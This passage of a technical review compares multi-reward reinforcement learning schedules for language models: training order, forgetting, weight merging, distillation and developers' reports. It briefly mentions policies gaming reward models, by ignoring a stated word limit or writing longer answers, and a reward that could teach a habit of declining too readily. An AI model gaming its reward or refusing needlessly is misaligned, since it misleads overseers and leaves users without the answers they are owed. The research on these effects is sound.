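| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| CaSiNo | 0.503 | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.443 |
| Craigslist | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.497 |
| Job Interview | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.471 |
| Calendar | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.541 | 0.641 |
| Marketplace | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.783 | 0.698 |
| Average | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.562 |

The planned order had the highest average score of the three and was the only one to match the specialists' average. It matched them only because of Calendar, where it scored 0.742 and the specialist scored 0.540. In the other five settings it scored below the specialists, by an average of 0.03.

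The Calendar result nevertheless shows later training improving an earlier skill. On a small validation set, the score was 0.62 after the Calendar stage. Without further training on scheduling, it rose to 0.73 after CaSiNo, a game about sharing camping supplies, and to 0.76 after Deal-or-No-Deal, then fell to 0.69 by the end. The earlier rise was hard to predict from the measured transfers, since training on either game alone had raised the Calendar score by no more than 0.07.

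The experiment tested only one random order and trained once with each order, so it can't show how often a planned order beats a random one. Hua and colleagues mixed the settings only when distilling the specialists into one model, not during reinforcement learning, so their result shows that order matters but not that sequential training is better than mixed training.

### How much a later stage really erases

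A model can retain a skill even when its score on that skill falls after a later training stage. *ACLArena* (2026) trained an agent on maths, web search, online shopping and instruction following in turn. The shopping stage cut its score on a factual search test from 45.2 to 14.6 and its AIME score from 23.3 to 6.0. The instruction-following stage then raised the search score to 33.5 without any search training, so much of the search ability must have survived.

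Ding and colleagues tested this more directly. Their model's maths score was 66.5 after the maths stage, fell to 59.9 after question answering and ended at 57.7 after writing. A short extra round of maths training raised it to 66.0, close to the maths specialist's 66.8, while scores in the other three domains changed by less than a point. This schedule had the highest average of any they tried, 66.4, although it included extra training on the domain they knew had declined. A similar extra round on all four domains gave an average of 65.8.

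They also recovered some of the lost maths accuracy without further training. They selected about 10% of the parameters they considered, choosing those that both maths and question answering used and that the two kinds of training had pushed in different directions. Resetting these to their values before the question-answering stage recovered 57% of the maths accuracy lost in that stage, and reduced question-answering accuracy by only 0.13 points. Resetting a selected 1.3% recovered 20% of the loss, compared with nothing for a random 1.3%.

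Answer format can also make forgetting look worse than it is. When Cai and colleagues rewarded maths answers for correctness alone, the maths score dropped drastically in the later chat stage. When they rewarded only correct answers with the reasoning and response tags in the right order, the score held up. Even so, one of their three-stage runs, with maths first, chat second and instruction following last, finished with a maths score of 0.9. With chat first and maths second, the score was 59.9. The model is unlikely to have lost nearly all its school mathematics in only one ordering, so a change in how it presented its answers is a more plausible cause.

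### Why conflict at one moment misses later damage

Gradient conflict may not be a reliable warning that training on one task will harm another, although a developer could measure it before any harm was done. Ding and colleagues found that the gradients for maths and question answering were almost perpendicular throughout mixed training, even though question answering was the stage that harmed maths the most when they trained on the tasks in sequence. They found both conflict and agreement within individual modules, but these largely cancelled out in the total gradient.

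A standard expansion shows how harm can occur without conflict. If a later stage moves the parameters by δ, the change in the maths loss is

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the maths loss before the move and H describes its curvature, averaged along the path. Gradient conflict concerns only the first term. At the end of a successful maths stage g is close to zero, because training has stopped finding improvements, so the first term is small whatever direction the next stage takes. The damage then comes from curvature. If the curvature is 2 in some direction, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. If it is 200, the same step raises it by 1.

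Ding and colleagues measured the curvature along the changes they had reverted. At the start of question-answering training, the curvature was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as along comparable random directions, as their account predicts. By the end of that stage it had become negative, so a measurement at one checkpoint can't represent the whole training path.

Lin and colleagues tested whether gradient conflict predicts harm. In each of 32 small trials, they updated a 4-billion-parameter model once on maths and then once on chat. They measured harm as how much the chat update lowered the probability the model gave to held-out maths answers. The rank correlation with harm was −0.19 for gradient conflict at the starting point and −0.22 for conflict calculated module by module. Both correlations are indistinguishable from zero, and both are negative, whereas they would be positive if more conflict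 predicted more harm.

A measure that covered both updates did better. Lin and colleagues measured what they call backtracking, where the maths update makes a token less likely and the chat update then makes it more likely again. If the first update lowers a token's log-probability by 0.02 and the second raises it by 0.01, the token adds 0.02 × 0.01 to the total. The correlation between backtracking and harm was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69.

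That correlation is modest and comes from an artificial test. The updates changed only the last block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the parameters. The maths answers were the model's own, with no check that they were right, and making an answer less likely does no harm if the answer is wrong. Backtracking can also be identified only after the second update. When Lin and colleagues used the first update alone to predict which tokens would rebound, they ranked a rebounding token above a non-rebounding one 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

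The experiment casts doubt on gradient conflict as an explanation for poor results in mixed training. Gradient surgery (PCGrad) may still help some models, but this would not prove that conflict was the problem, because PCGrad also changes the size of the update and the balance between domains.

### When order matters and when mixing is enough

The strongest result for plain mixing comes from *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on maths, code, science, instruction following and tool use. The model trained on all five domains together beat the specialist for the relevant domain on six of nine benchmarks. It was about two points behind on both coding tests and level on one science test. Each specialist had 400 training steps, while the mixed model had 1,000 across all five domains, so it received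 less training in each.

The next table compares the experiments. Each figure is an average out of 100 over the trained domains or their benchmarks, and only figures in the same row are comparable. The specialists' column uses each specialist's score on its own domain, and the mixed column covers reinforcement learning only.

| Experiment | Specialists | Worst order | Best order | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
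| Cai and colleagues, Qwen | 54.6 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 48.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, with puzzles | 47.1 | 41.4 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, with logic | 69.7 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 71.9 |
| Ding and colleagues | 67.3 | 64.2 (one order) | 64.2 (one order) | 65.6 |
| Hua and colleagues | 61.9 | 56.2 | 62.7 | not tested |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | 60.2 | not tested | not tested | 61.2 |

Order matters most when training on one domain badly damages performance on another. This happened with science and maths in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the best and worst orders were almost 14 points apart. Order mattered much less for maths and chat on Qwen. A model trained in a good order can match the specialists on average, but finding that order takes either many full runs or a separate run for each domain to measure transfer.

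Mixing is the safer choice for a developer who has no such measurements. In the table, it scores at most 2.3 points below the best order, while a bad order can score far lower. The clearest exception is *Omni-Thinker*, where a planned order beat the mixture in a fair comparison.

Mixed training matched the specialists on average in the three comparisons where a rule could check every answer, but fell short in the two where a reward model or a language-model judge scored one of the domains. Lin and colleagues, whose mixture included chat scored by a reward model, also found that mixed training trailed separate training, most clearly in maths, chat and instruction following. This pattern comes from a handful of experiments, nearly all on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Chat and creative writing also differ from maths in their prompts and in the length and style of a good answer, and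 any of these differences could cause the interference even if the rewards were equally reliable.

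## Experiments on training specialists and merging them

A developer can train a separate copy of the model for each reward or domain and combine the copies afterwards, instead of optimising several rewards in one run. Each specialist gets its own data, settings and training length, and the specialists can be trained in parallel. Combining them is the difficult part. Developers have tried averaging the specialists' weights, blending their internal calculations as they generate text, and training a student model to imitate them all.

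### Averaging the weights

*Rewarded soups*, a method from 2023, trains one policy per reward from the same starting model and then interpolates between their weights. With starting weights θ₀ and specialists θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model is

θ₀ + w₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + w₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

where w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. A merge takes minutes, so a developer can try many trade-offs without further training. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reports that the merged policies are Pareto-optimal. That is an experimental finding, since halving a change in the weights need not halve its effect on the answers.

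Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, merged three specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering, all trained from one 30-billion-parameter model. A plain average of their weights includes only a third of each specialist's change from that model, and it kept 33% of the specialists' improvement. Task arithmetic, which adds up the changes with multipliers that can total more than 1, kept 86%.

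### Blending internal states

In *EMORL*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 220-million-parameter model to write counsellors' replies that reflect what a client said, show empathy and read fluently. They trained a separate copy for each reward, although all three rewards apply to the same reply. For each token, each of the three copies computes a hidden state, the list of numbers from which the last layer calculates the next token's probabilities. That layer receives a weighted sum of the three hidden states. A search that repeatedly narrows to the best region finds the weights for this sum in 135 trials, whereas a full grid would take 32,768.

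Kong and colleagues report that their method uses less data than joint training, but they count only the slowest of the three training runs plus the search for weights. The last column also includes the other two runs.

| | Joint training, equal weights | EMORL, as reported | EMORL, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 23,398 | 17,529 | 29,474 |
| Seconds | 5,968 | 6,573 | 10,434 |

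In total, EMORL used 26% more examples and 75% more computing time than joint training, although the joint runs varied by about a third between seeds. EMORL's average score on the main dataset was lower, at 0.79 against 0.84, but two mental health experts rated the two methods almost equally. Averaging the specialists' weights gave a score of only 0.70, and averaging their token predictions gave 0.59.

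The blend lets a developer change the balance between goals without retraining, but every specialist must run for each token generated. The search gave the fluency specialist an average weight of just 0.09, compared with 0.94 for reflection and 0.59 for empathy, so the final model made little use of it.

### Distilling from several teachers

On-policy distillation produces one ordinary model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) reports that developers have used it with multiple teachers to train several released models, including GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Flash.

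In Ma and colleagues' version, the student starts from the same checkpoint as the specialists. It writes an answer to a prompt, and the prompt's domain selects the teacher. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of token y at position t is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the advantage is −2.3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the student. No reward enters the calculation, and the signal disappears once student and teacher agree.

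The student learns quickly because every token gets its own advantage. Its instruction-following performance levelled off after about 25,000 samples, whereas mixed training needed at least 150,000 to approach that level. The 25,000 figure excludes the samples used to train the teacher.

Distillation kept 94% of the specialists' improvement, compared with 88% for mixed training, 82% for fine-tuning on the specialists' answers and 78% for sequential training. About 60% of distillation's lead over mixed training comes from software engineering, where distillation solved 50.4% of the 500 test problems and mixed training solved 48.8%, a difference of eight problems.

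Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences between the methods in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*. They trained specialists in maths, science, code, instruction following and tool use, then merged them by task arithmetic with a multiplier of 0.6. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, along with results on IFBench (instruction following) and AIME 2026 (maths).

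| Method | 4B average | 4B IFBench | 8B average | 8B IFBench | 8B AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Separate specialists | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 39.9 |
| Merged weights | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Mixed training | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 42.8 | 41.0 |

Distillation preserved the instruction-following gains best, while merging and mixed training did better at maths. Training on maths also helps with science, and vice versa. The weight changes for maths, science and code point in similar directions, so merging reinforces what they share. The changes for instruction following are nearly perpendicular to the others, so merging doesn't reinforce them in the same way. On IFBench the merge kept 57% and 66% of the specialist's gain, close to the 60% of the weight change that it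 applied. A larger multiplier might have kept more of the gain, but could have overshot in maths.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that weight merging recovered 96.6% of the teachers' gains when their domains overlapped little and 87.9% in a set of agent tasks, so unrelated domains are not always harder to merge. Merging also recovered more of the gains at 8 billion parameters (99.0%) than at 1.7 billion (87.3%).

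### Two rewards on the same answer

When two rewards apply to the same answer, the prompt cannot determine which teacher to use, so Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) blend the teachers at every token in *SMOPD*. For tool calling, they used GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, to train one teacher with 90% of the weight on accuracy and 10% on format, and another with the weights reversed. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the average of the two teachers' next-token probabilities. The student also trains on both rewards with equal weights throughout.

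The table gives the sum of the accuracy reward, from −3 to 3, and the format reward, 0 or 1.

| Training | 1.5B score | 1.5B correct format | 3B score | 3B correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.787 | 5.0% | 2.758 | 97.5% |
| GDPO | 1.849 | 8.8% | 2.728 | 97.5% |
| Accuracy teacher | 1.791 | 1.2% | 2.745 | 95.0% |
| Format teacher | 2.746 | 97.5% | 2.712 | 97.2% |
| Merged student | 2.740 | 97.5% | 2.738 | 97.5% |

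The merged 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 48% higher than GDPO, almost entirely because it learned the format. The format teacher learned it just as well, so a single GDPO run with different weights would have given the same score. With 3 billion parameters, plain GRPO scored slightly higher than every other method. The test has only 80 prompts. Joint training can also learn the format. Liu and colleagues' GDPO runs on a model of the same family and size produced the correct format about 81% of the time on another benchmark.

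Merging looks more useful on new tools. On one held-out benchmark of 597 items, the smaller merged student got 87.1% right, compared with 83.6% for GDPO and 80.2% for the format teacher. But on another, the student got 70.7% and GDPO got 72.6%.

A second experiment used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, with more balanced teacher weights of 70:30 and 30:70. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

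| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 4.990 | 6.006 | 5.498 |
| Helpfulness teacher | 5.153 | 5.848 | 5.500 |
| Harmlessness teacher | 4.865 | 6.179 | 5.522 |
| Merged, imitation only | 5.011 | 6.077 | 5.544 |
| Merged, imitation and rewards | 5.099 | 6.178 | 5.639 |

The full method nearly matched each teacher on that teacher's own goal, which is the best evidence for merging in these experiments. Two thirds of its gain over GDPO appeared only when the student also trained on the rewards. The advantage was smaller on two 3-billion-parameter models, and on one of them another joint method, GD²PO, scored higher. The experiments used the same reward models to train and test every policy, so these scores would not reveal reward hacking.

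The household cleaners example suggests why imitation alone fell short. A helpfulness teacher might give full details, and a harmlessness teacher might refuse. A student that matches an equal blend of the two would do each about half the time. Neither teacher writes a warning that names the products to keep apart, so imitation does not train the student to write one. A combined reward scores that answer directly.

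The same signal is missing when the prompt selects the teacher. The student copies whatever balance between goals each teacher learned, so a developer who wants shorter maths answers has to retrain the maths teacher or add a reward for the student.

### Using teachers to strengthen the reward signal

A student trained by imitation also tends to stay near its teachers' level, which is a particular drawback if the student is the larger model. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter specialist for each of four puzzle tasks and used the four specialists to train one 8-billion-parameter student.

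Their method, on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), lets the reward determine the update. Let g be the change in next-token scores that the reward calls for, and let d be the direction, with length 1, in which the teacher's own training changed its scores at the same point. OPRD replaces g with

g + λ(d·g)d

With λ = 0.5, the part of the update that lies along the teacher's direction grows by half and the rest stays the same. This applies even when the update points against that direction, though the method phases in the increase gradually in that case. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, g is zero and the teacher has no influence.

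| Policy | Knights & Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 57.50 | 46.58 | 32.00 | 42.50 | 44.65 |
| Untrained student | 11.00 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.04 |
| Mixed training | 64.90 | 43.91 | 35.90 | 46.00 | 47.68 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 57.10 | 37.70 | 35.50 | 42.10 | 43.10 |
| Distillation plus rewards (KDRL) | 65.90 | 44.09 | 35.00 | 44.90 | 47.47 |
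| OPRD | 80.70 | 59.68 | 39.70 | 55.00 | 58.77 |

Ordinary distillation improved quickly and levelled off near the specialists' average. Mixed training improved more slowly but ended with a higher score. The scores for trained students are averages of five checkpoints over 300 updates, so they depend on how fast a student learned as well as its final quality. Every method gave the student the same number of updates and answers, but this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the four specialists. All four tasks have checkable answers, and Park and colleagues did not test rewards that conflict on the same answer.

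### Specialists that have moved too far

Merging is easiest when short reinforcement learning runs leave the specialists close to their starting model. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied specialists that had moved further, mostly after large-scale fine-tuning on worked examples. They measured the distance by the overlap between student and teacher, meaning the share of their 32 most likely next tokens that they have in common. When the overlap is low, the student seldom writes the tokens the teacher prefers, so it gets little useful feedback on them.

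The next table shows the share of the specialists' average gain that each method recovered. One set of specialists came from a company's internal 35-billion-parameter model and the other from a public 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Six internal specialists | Five public specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weight average | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Training on specialists' answers | 24.2% | 51.8% |
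| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Best earlier method (IM-MOPD) | 79.8% | 94.1% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 97.0% | 97.5% |

The internal specialists improved on the student by only 3.6 points on average, so the difference between 30% and 97% of that gain is 2.4 points. The public specialists improved on it by 26.9 points. Overlap started in a similar range in both sets, from about 66% to 86%, yet ordinary distillation did far better on the public set, so overlap alone does not explain the results.

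Liang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The unaltered method recovered 91.3% of the gain before a short final repair stage. Starting from the original student instead of a plain average of all the models reduced this to 71.4%. Choosing prompts at random, rather than those that a specialist solves and the student fails, reduced it to 77.4%. Random prompts raised the overlap, probably because student and teacher already agreed on most of them. A high overlap therefore doesn't prove that the student has learned the skill.

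Averaging the training loss over all tokens cut recovery to 60.7%, because domains with long answers then dominate the average. The student's answers averaged 5,500 tokens in general reasoning and 1,100 in perception, so with equal numbers of prompts, reasoning would count five times as much. *Open-MOPD* (2026) attributes uneven results across domains to the same cause. Removing an extra teacher that keeps the student near its starting point, much like a KL penalty, also reduced recovery, to 60.8%.

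The starting point mattered in two other studies. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merged five specialists in image tasks. Before distillation, the equal-weight merge scored 67.6, about what the original model reached after 200 distillation updates. Fifty updates raised the merge to 69.8, compared with 70.9 for the best specialist in each domain. Starting from the strongest single specialist worked almost as well, at 69.7. Two of the specialists, including that one, had already trained on several domains, which probably made all five easier to combine.

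A developer can also fine-tune the student on the specialists' answers before on-policy distillation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on two customer-service tasks and two games in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*. On the telecoms task, they estimated how often an 8-billion-parameter student would succeed four times in a row. The rate was 64.9% after fine-tuning alone, 58.3% after on-policy distillation alone and 69.4% after both, compared with 67.8% for the specialist. The methods differed much less on most of the other tasks.

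### Counting every specialist

If training all five of Wu and colleagues' specialists takes 1 unit of compute, mixed training takes about 0.6. Merging takes the same 1 unit to train the specialists, plus a few minutes to combine them. Distillation also needs the trained specialists, so although its own training stage takes less than 0.2 units, the least of any method, its total of up to 1.2 is the highest.

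Wang, Bao and colleagues' method needs three training runs of equal length, two for the teachers and one for the student. The 1.5-billion-parameter version took 450 steps in total, while the GDPO run it beat took 150. The researchers did not test a 450-step GDPO run.

Distillation also requires memory for the teachers. Five 30-billion-parameter teachers take about 300 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Ma and colleagues ran theirs on separate hardware. The teachers scored finished answers while the student wrote others, so scoring added almost no waiting time. Chang and colleagues kept their teachers in ordinary computer memory and moved them onto the GPUs one domain at a time.

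Training separate specialists can save compute when a developer keeps revising the model. Suppose each of the five specialists takes 0.2 units of compute, and any change to one domain means repeating a mixed run in full. Each revision then takes 0.6 units with mixed training, about 0.2 with merging and up to 0.4 with distillation. On those assumptions, merging matches mixed training's total compute after one revision, and distillation does so after three. Mixed training may also take more compute than Wu and colleagues found. Wang, Xu and colleagues estimate that one mixed run takes about as much as all the specialists together, in which case merging and distillation would both use less in total from the first revision.

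## What developers report from their own training runs

Most of the experiments so far used small models and tried to change one thing at a time. Developers preparing a model for release use more rewards and change whatever seems likely to help. They seldom train a second model for comparison, and they have little reason to publish recipes that failed.

### Nemotron-Cascade, stage by stage

Wang and colleagues published scores after every stage of Nemotron-Cascade's training, so readers can see what each reward improved and what it made worse. They first fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3 models on worked examples from many domains. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on human preferences, instruction following, maths, competitive programming and software repair, in that order.

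The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter model, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user requests. IFEval measures how often the model obeys every checkable instruction in a prompt, such as a word limit. AIME 2025 tests maths, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether the model can fix real software bugs.

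| Latest stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Code | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

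Each stage clearly improved the score on its own benchmark, and the finished model scored within 2.2 points of its best result on all five benchmarks. It lost 1.8 points on AIME after the maths stage, which is about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

The biggest gain in programming came from the preference stage, even though it used no maths or programming prompts. It added 10.5 points to the LiveCodeBench score, compared with 4.1 from the code stage. Wang and colleagues explain that the preference stage made the model less wordy and repetitive. The stage limited the length of answers, and the reward model usually gave unfinished ones low scores. A more concise model is more likely to reach a solution before it runs out of tokens.

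The quality of the reward model affected this benefit. In trials, a different 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. Its final accuracy on AIME 2025 was around 3% lower than with the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

### The fall in instruction following

The preference stage also sharply reduced the IFEval score, from 70.8 to 50.1, and cut the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 69.8 to 56.2.

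Wang and colleagues mainly blame an overlap between the preference-stage prompts and those in IFEval, which meant that training changed the model's behaviour on the kind of request IFEval uses. They add that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict instructions. For example, if a user asks for a summary of at most 300 words, a reward model may score a detailed 350-word summary above a less detailed one that keeps to the limit, and the policy then learns to ignore the limit.

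The model's score on IFBench, which tests less familiar kinds of instruction, rose from 21.2 to 24.5 in the same stage, so it had not become worse at following instructions in general.

The next stage repaired the damage by rewarding answers that passed a rule-based check of each instruction. This reward has the opposite weakness, because a badly written summary of 290 words passes the check. In early runs that used only the check, human preference scores fell.

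For the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, the developers avoided most of this loss by limiting instruction training to answers the model gave directly, without reasoning first. They suspect that a model already trained on preferences is less likely to produce poor answers that pass the check when it answers this way. After about 3,000 steps, the model's IFEval score had risen to 90.4 and its ArenaHard score had fallen by 2.1 points. Much of the improvement carried over to answers written after reasoning, which scored 85.3 on IFEval.

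That option was not available for the models that always reason first, so they were trained on the combined reward described earlier, which counts answer quality only if the answer follows the instruction. The 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 56.2 to 81.3, and its ArenaHard score fell from 93.1 to 90.2.

As a further side effect, instruction training made the policy's answers less varied and shortened its reasoning, by about 20% on programming problems. A separate 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering lost 2.8 points on AIME 2025 during instruction training. Maths training, which sampled answers more randomly, then restored the variety and added 7.9 points.

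Wang and colleagues also tried training on instruction following before human preferences and got "much worse results", but they give no figures. They had earlier tried training on maths and code before both. They found that when preferences came first, maths training started from a better model and needed fewer steps.

### Why the model forgot so little

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why later stages did so little harm:

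- The policy trains on answers it writes itself, so an old behaviour keeps turning up as long as it still earns reward.
- Reinforcement learning raises the average reward and does not force the model to reproduce particular text, so useful knowledge can survive.
- The rewards in different domains mostly agree, since accurate and concise answers do well in all of them.
- The developers kept the prompts in different stages as distinct as they could, and moved from general skills to specialised ones so that generic habits would not overwrite the specialised skills.

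They also say that, despite this protection, a model may still forget if the reward in a new domain sharply conflicts with an earlier one, especially if the two domains have similar prompts. Their example is rewarding short answers after rewarding detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The fall in IFEval scores fits this condition well, because the prompts overlapped and the reward model could favour answers that broke an instruction.

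The first two reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because they apply to any reinforcement learning of this kind. They applied equally to the Llama model in Cai and colleagues' experiment, and its chat score still collapsed when maths training followed chat training. A maths stage also samples only answers to maths problems, so it does not train the policy to answer requests for advice.

Agreement between the rewards and separation of the prompts are more convincing. The developers have some evidence that separating the prompts helped, because accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2% when they left maths prompts in the preference stage. Part of that loss may have come from the reward model scoring maths answers inaccurately.

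The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may have helped too. The Nemotron-Cascade models were fine-tuned on worked examples in all the main domains, so each later stage had less to change. Yang and colleagues found large differences between training orders, but they started from a model that had not been fine-tuned this way.

### No mixed run for comparison

Wang and colleagues showed that training on five rewards in a carefully planned sequence can work. They did not train the same models on the same rewards in mixed batches, so their results don't establish whether the sequence works better than mixing.

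The nearest comparison for the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade is Qwen3-8B, whose developers started from the same pretrained model. Wang and colleagues cite the Qwen3 family as an example of joint training on prompts from different domains. The finished Nemotron-Cascade scored 80.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 67.3 for Qwen3-8B. But it had already reached 72.8 before any reinforcement learning, so training on worked examples accounts for a large part of the lead.

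The programming results look better for sequential training. Nemotron-Cascade scored 56.7 on LiveCodeBench before reinforcement learning, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 58.3, and 71.1 afterwards. But the two models' training differed in prompts and rewards as well as schedule, and any of these could explain the result.

The developers ran one controlled test of mixing, within the preference stage. They trained one copy of the model to answer only directly, another to answer only after reasoning, and a third on batches split evenly between the two. The third did best overall, even on tests where the model always reasoned first. This result supports mixing, but the test mixed two ways of answering under one reward, not two rewards.

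### A second schedule that combines all the methods

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a larger successor with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Its schedule combines sequential training, mixed training and distillation.

| Stage | Approximate steps |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 180 |
| Science questions, tool use and structured output, mixed | 70 |
| Distillation from three teachers | 40–50 |
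| Human preferences | 30 |
| Long documents | 30 |
| Code, then software repair | not given here |

The developers trained the model on instruction following before human preferences, reversing the order that had previously worked. They had found that instruction training lowers human preference scores, but their new preference training barely affects instruction following. So they could push instruction following as far as possible and repair the damage later. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench after instruction training and 82.9% at the end of training.

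The developers attribute the change of order to better fine-tuning data and harder training tasks, which altered how the model behaves. The preference stage also changed, from about 800 steps without a KL penalty in the first Nemotron-Cascade to about 30 steps with one in the second. The reward model now reasoned about pairs of answers before scoring them. Any of these changes could have protected instruction following, so the two schedules contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

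Another finding from the first project did not carry over. Training preferences in both answering modes still slightly improved results on some benchmarks, but it now reduced instruction following by more than later training could recover. The developers therefore used only answers written after reasoning.

### Where the developers chose to mix

The mixed stage consisted of about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output, in which answers must follow a set format. The developers combined the three to limit the waiting time described earlier and because they saw no benchmark get worse. Scores for general knowledge, tool use and instruction following improved.

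"No loss" here is relative to the model that entered the stage. The developers do not report training the three domains separately, so separate stages might have raised the scores further.

For long documents, they did the opposite and trained on that domain alone, because scores on unrelated benchmarks fell when they added other domains to that stage. Their rule is to combine domains only when the domains appear not to interfere with each other. This requires trial runs, but it lets the schedule differ between rewards.

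### Distillation as a repair stage

The developers planned the order of the training tasks, but scores still rose and fell as they added each one. They also noticed that some checkable rewards made the model's reasoning shorter and less varied, which hurt its performance in maths. They therefore put on-policy distillation in the middle of the schedule.

The developers used three teachers, all from the same fine-tuned model. One was the best checkpoint from the instruction and mixed stages, and another was trained only on human preferences. The maths teacher was the fine-tuned model itself, before any reinforcement learning, so the developers were in effect using an old copy of the model to restore a skill that later training had weakened.

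The repair took few training steps. On the harder prompts in a newer version of ArenaHard, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of ordinary preference training reached 80.7. The two methods scored almost the same in creative writing, at 71.0 and 71.2. When the developers trained only on maths, distillation raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, and GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps.

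These step counts exclude the reinforcement learning used to train the preference teacher. The maths teacher needed no extra training because the developers already had it. Saving old checkpoints is therefore an easy precaution for anyone who trains in stages.

The finished model beat Nemotron 3 Nano, another Nvidia model built on the same pretrained network, on nearly every benchmark. The developers take this as evidence for their schedule. But they also used new fine-tuning data, including millions of maths examples, and did not train a version with that data and a simpler schedule.

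### Developers who started with specialists

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model that Motif Technologies trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from 13 domains. The developers decided from the start against training one policy on all of them. They give three reasons: some answers take much longer to check than others, the rewards vary by very different amounts, and mixing unrelated rewards links failures that would otherwise stay separate.

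The rewards differ widely from task to task. A task in a computer terminal may take up to 100 turns and an hour, and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. On questions about long documents, a correct answer earns 1, a partial answer 0.666, declining to answer 0.333 and a wrong answer 0. In Korean conversation, a reply that passes every quality check earns the most if it is between 512 and 1,023 tokens long.

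Each reward could teach the policy a bad habit, such as declining too readily or aiming for a certain length whatever the question. In a mixed run, the habit could spread to maths answers before anyone found its cause. Separate runs would confine it to one specialist model, which the developers could retrain.

The developers trained seven specialists rather than one for each of the 13 domains. Six came from reinforcement learning runs. A domain got its own run if it had enough data, and domains with closely related tasks and rewards shared one. The seventh, for software engineering, learned from successful solutions without reinforcement learning. Distillation then combined all seven. Some specialists therefore came from small mixed runs, and the developers' main decision was which rewards to keep apart. They trained no policy on all 13 domains, so nobody knows how much damage the separation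 prevented.

The South Korean company Naver found more direct evidence of conflict when it built a medical model with 31 billion parameters in 2026. Examination questions and diagnoses have known answers, but a consultation has no single correct reply, so a language model has to grade the reply against a list of criteria. When Naver fine-tuned its starting model on consultations, it got better at them but worse on two tests of medical knowledge and case reasoning. Mixing in multiple-choice questions did not prevent the loss. Naver therefore trained four specialists, for open questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnosis and consultations, and distilled them into one model.

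Naver also trained a mixed model, which few developers do. Mixed training and distillation had almost the same average over six benchmarks (65.9 and 66.1), but their strengths differed. Mixed training scored 58.3 on a test of requests from clinicians, above distillation's 50.2. On difficult examination questions it scored 50.6, below both distillation (56.3) and the original model (53.9).

The two approaches had different starting points, so the examination result is not clear evidence that mixed rewards do harm. The mixed run began from a model that had lost 5.6 points on the examination questions after being fine-tuned on consultations. Mixed reinforcement learning won back 2.3 of those points, so the damage came from the fine-tuning, and a mixed run from the original model might have avoided it. When Naver repeated the comparison on another starting model, the model trained on mixed rewards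 scored below the original on only one of the six tests.

### When the easier reward takes over

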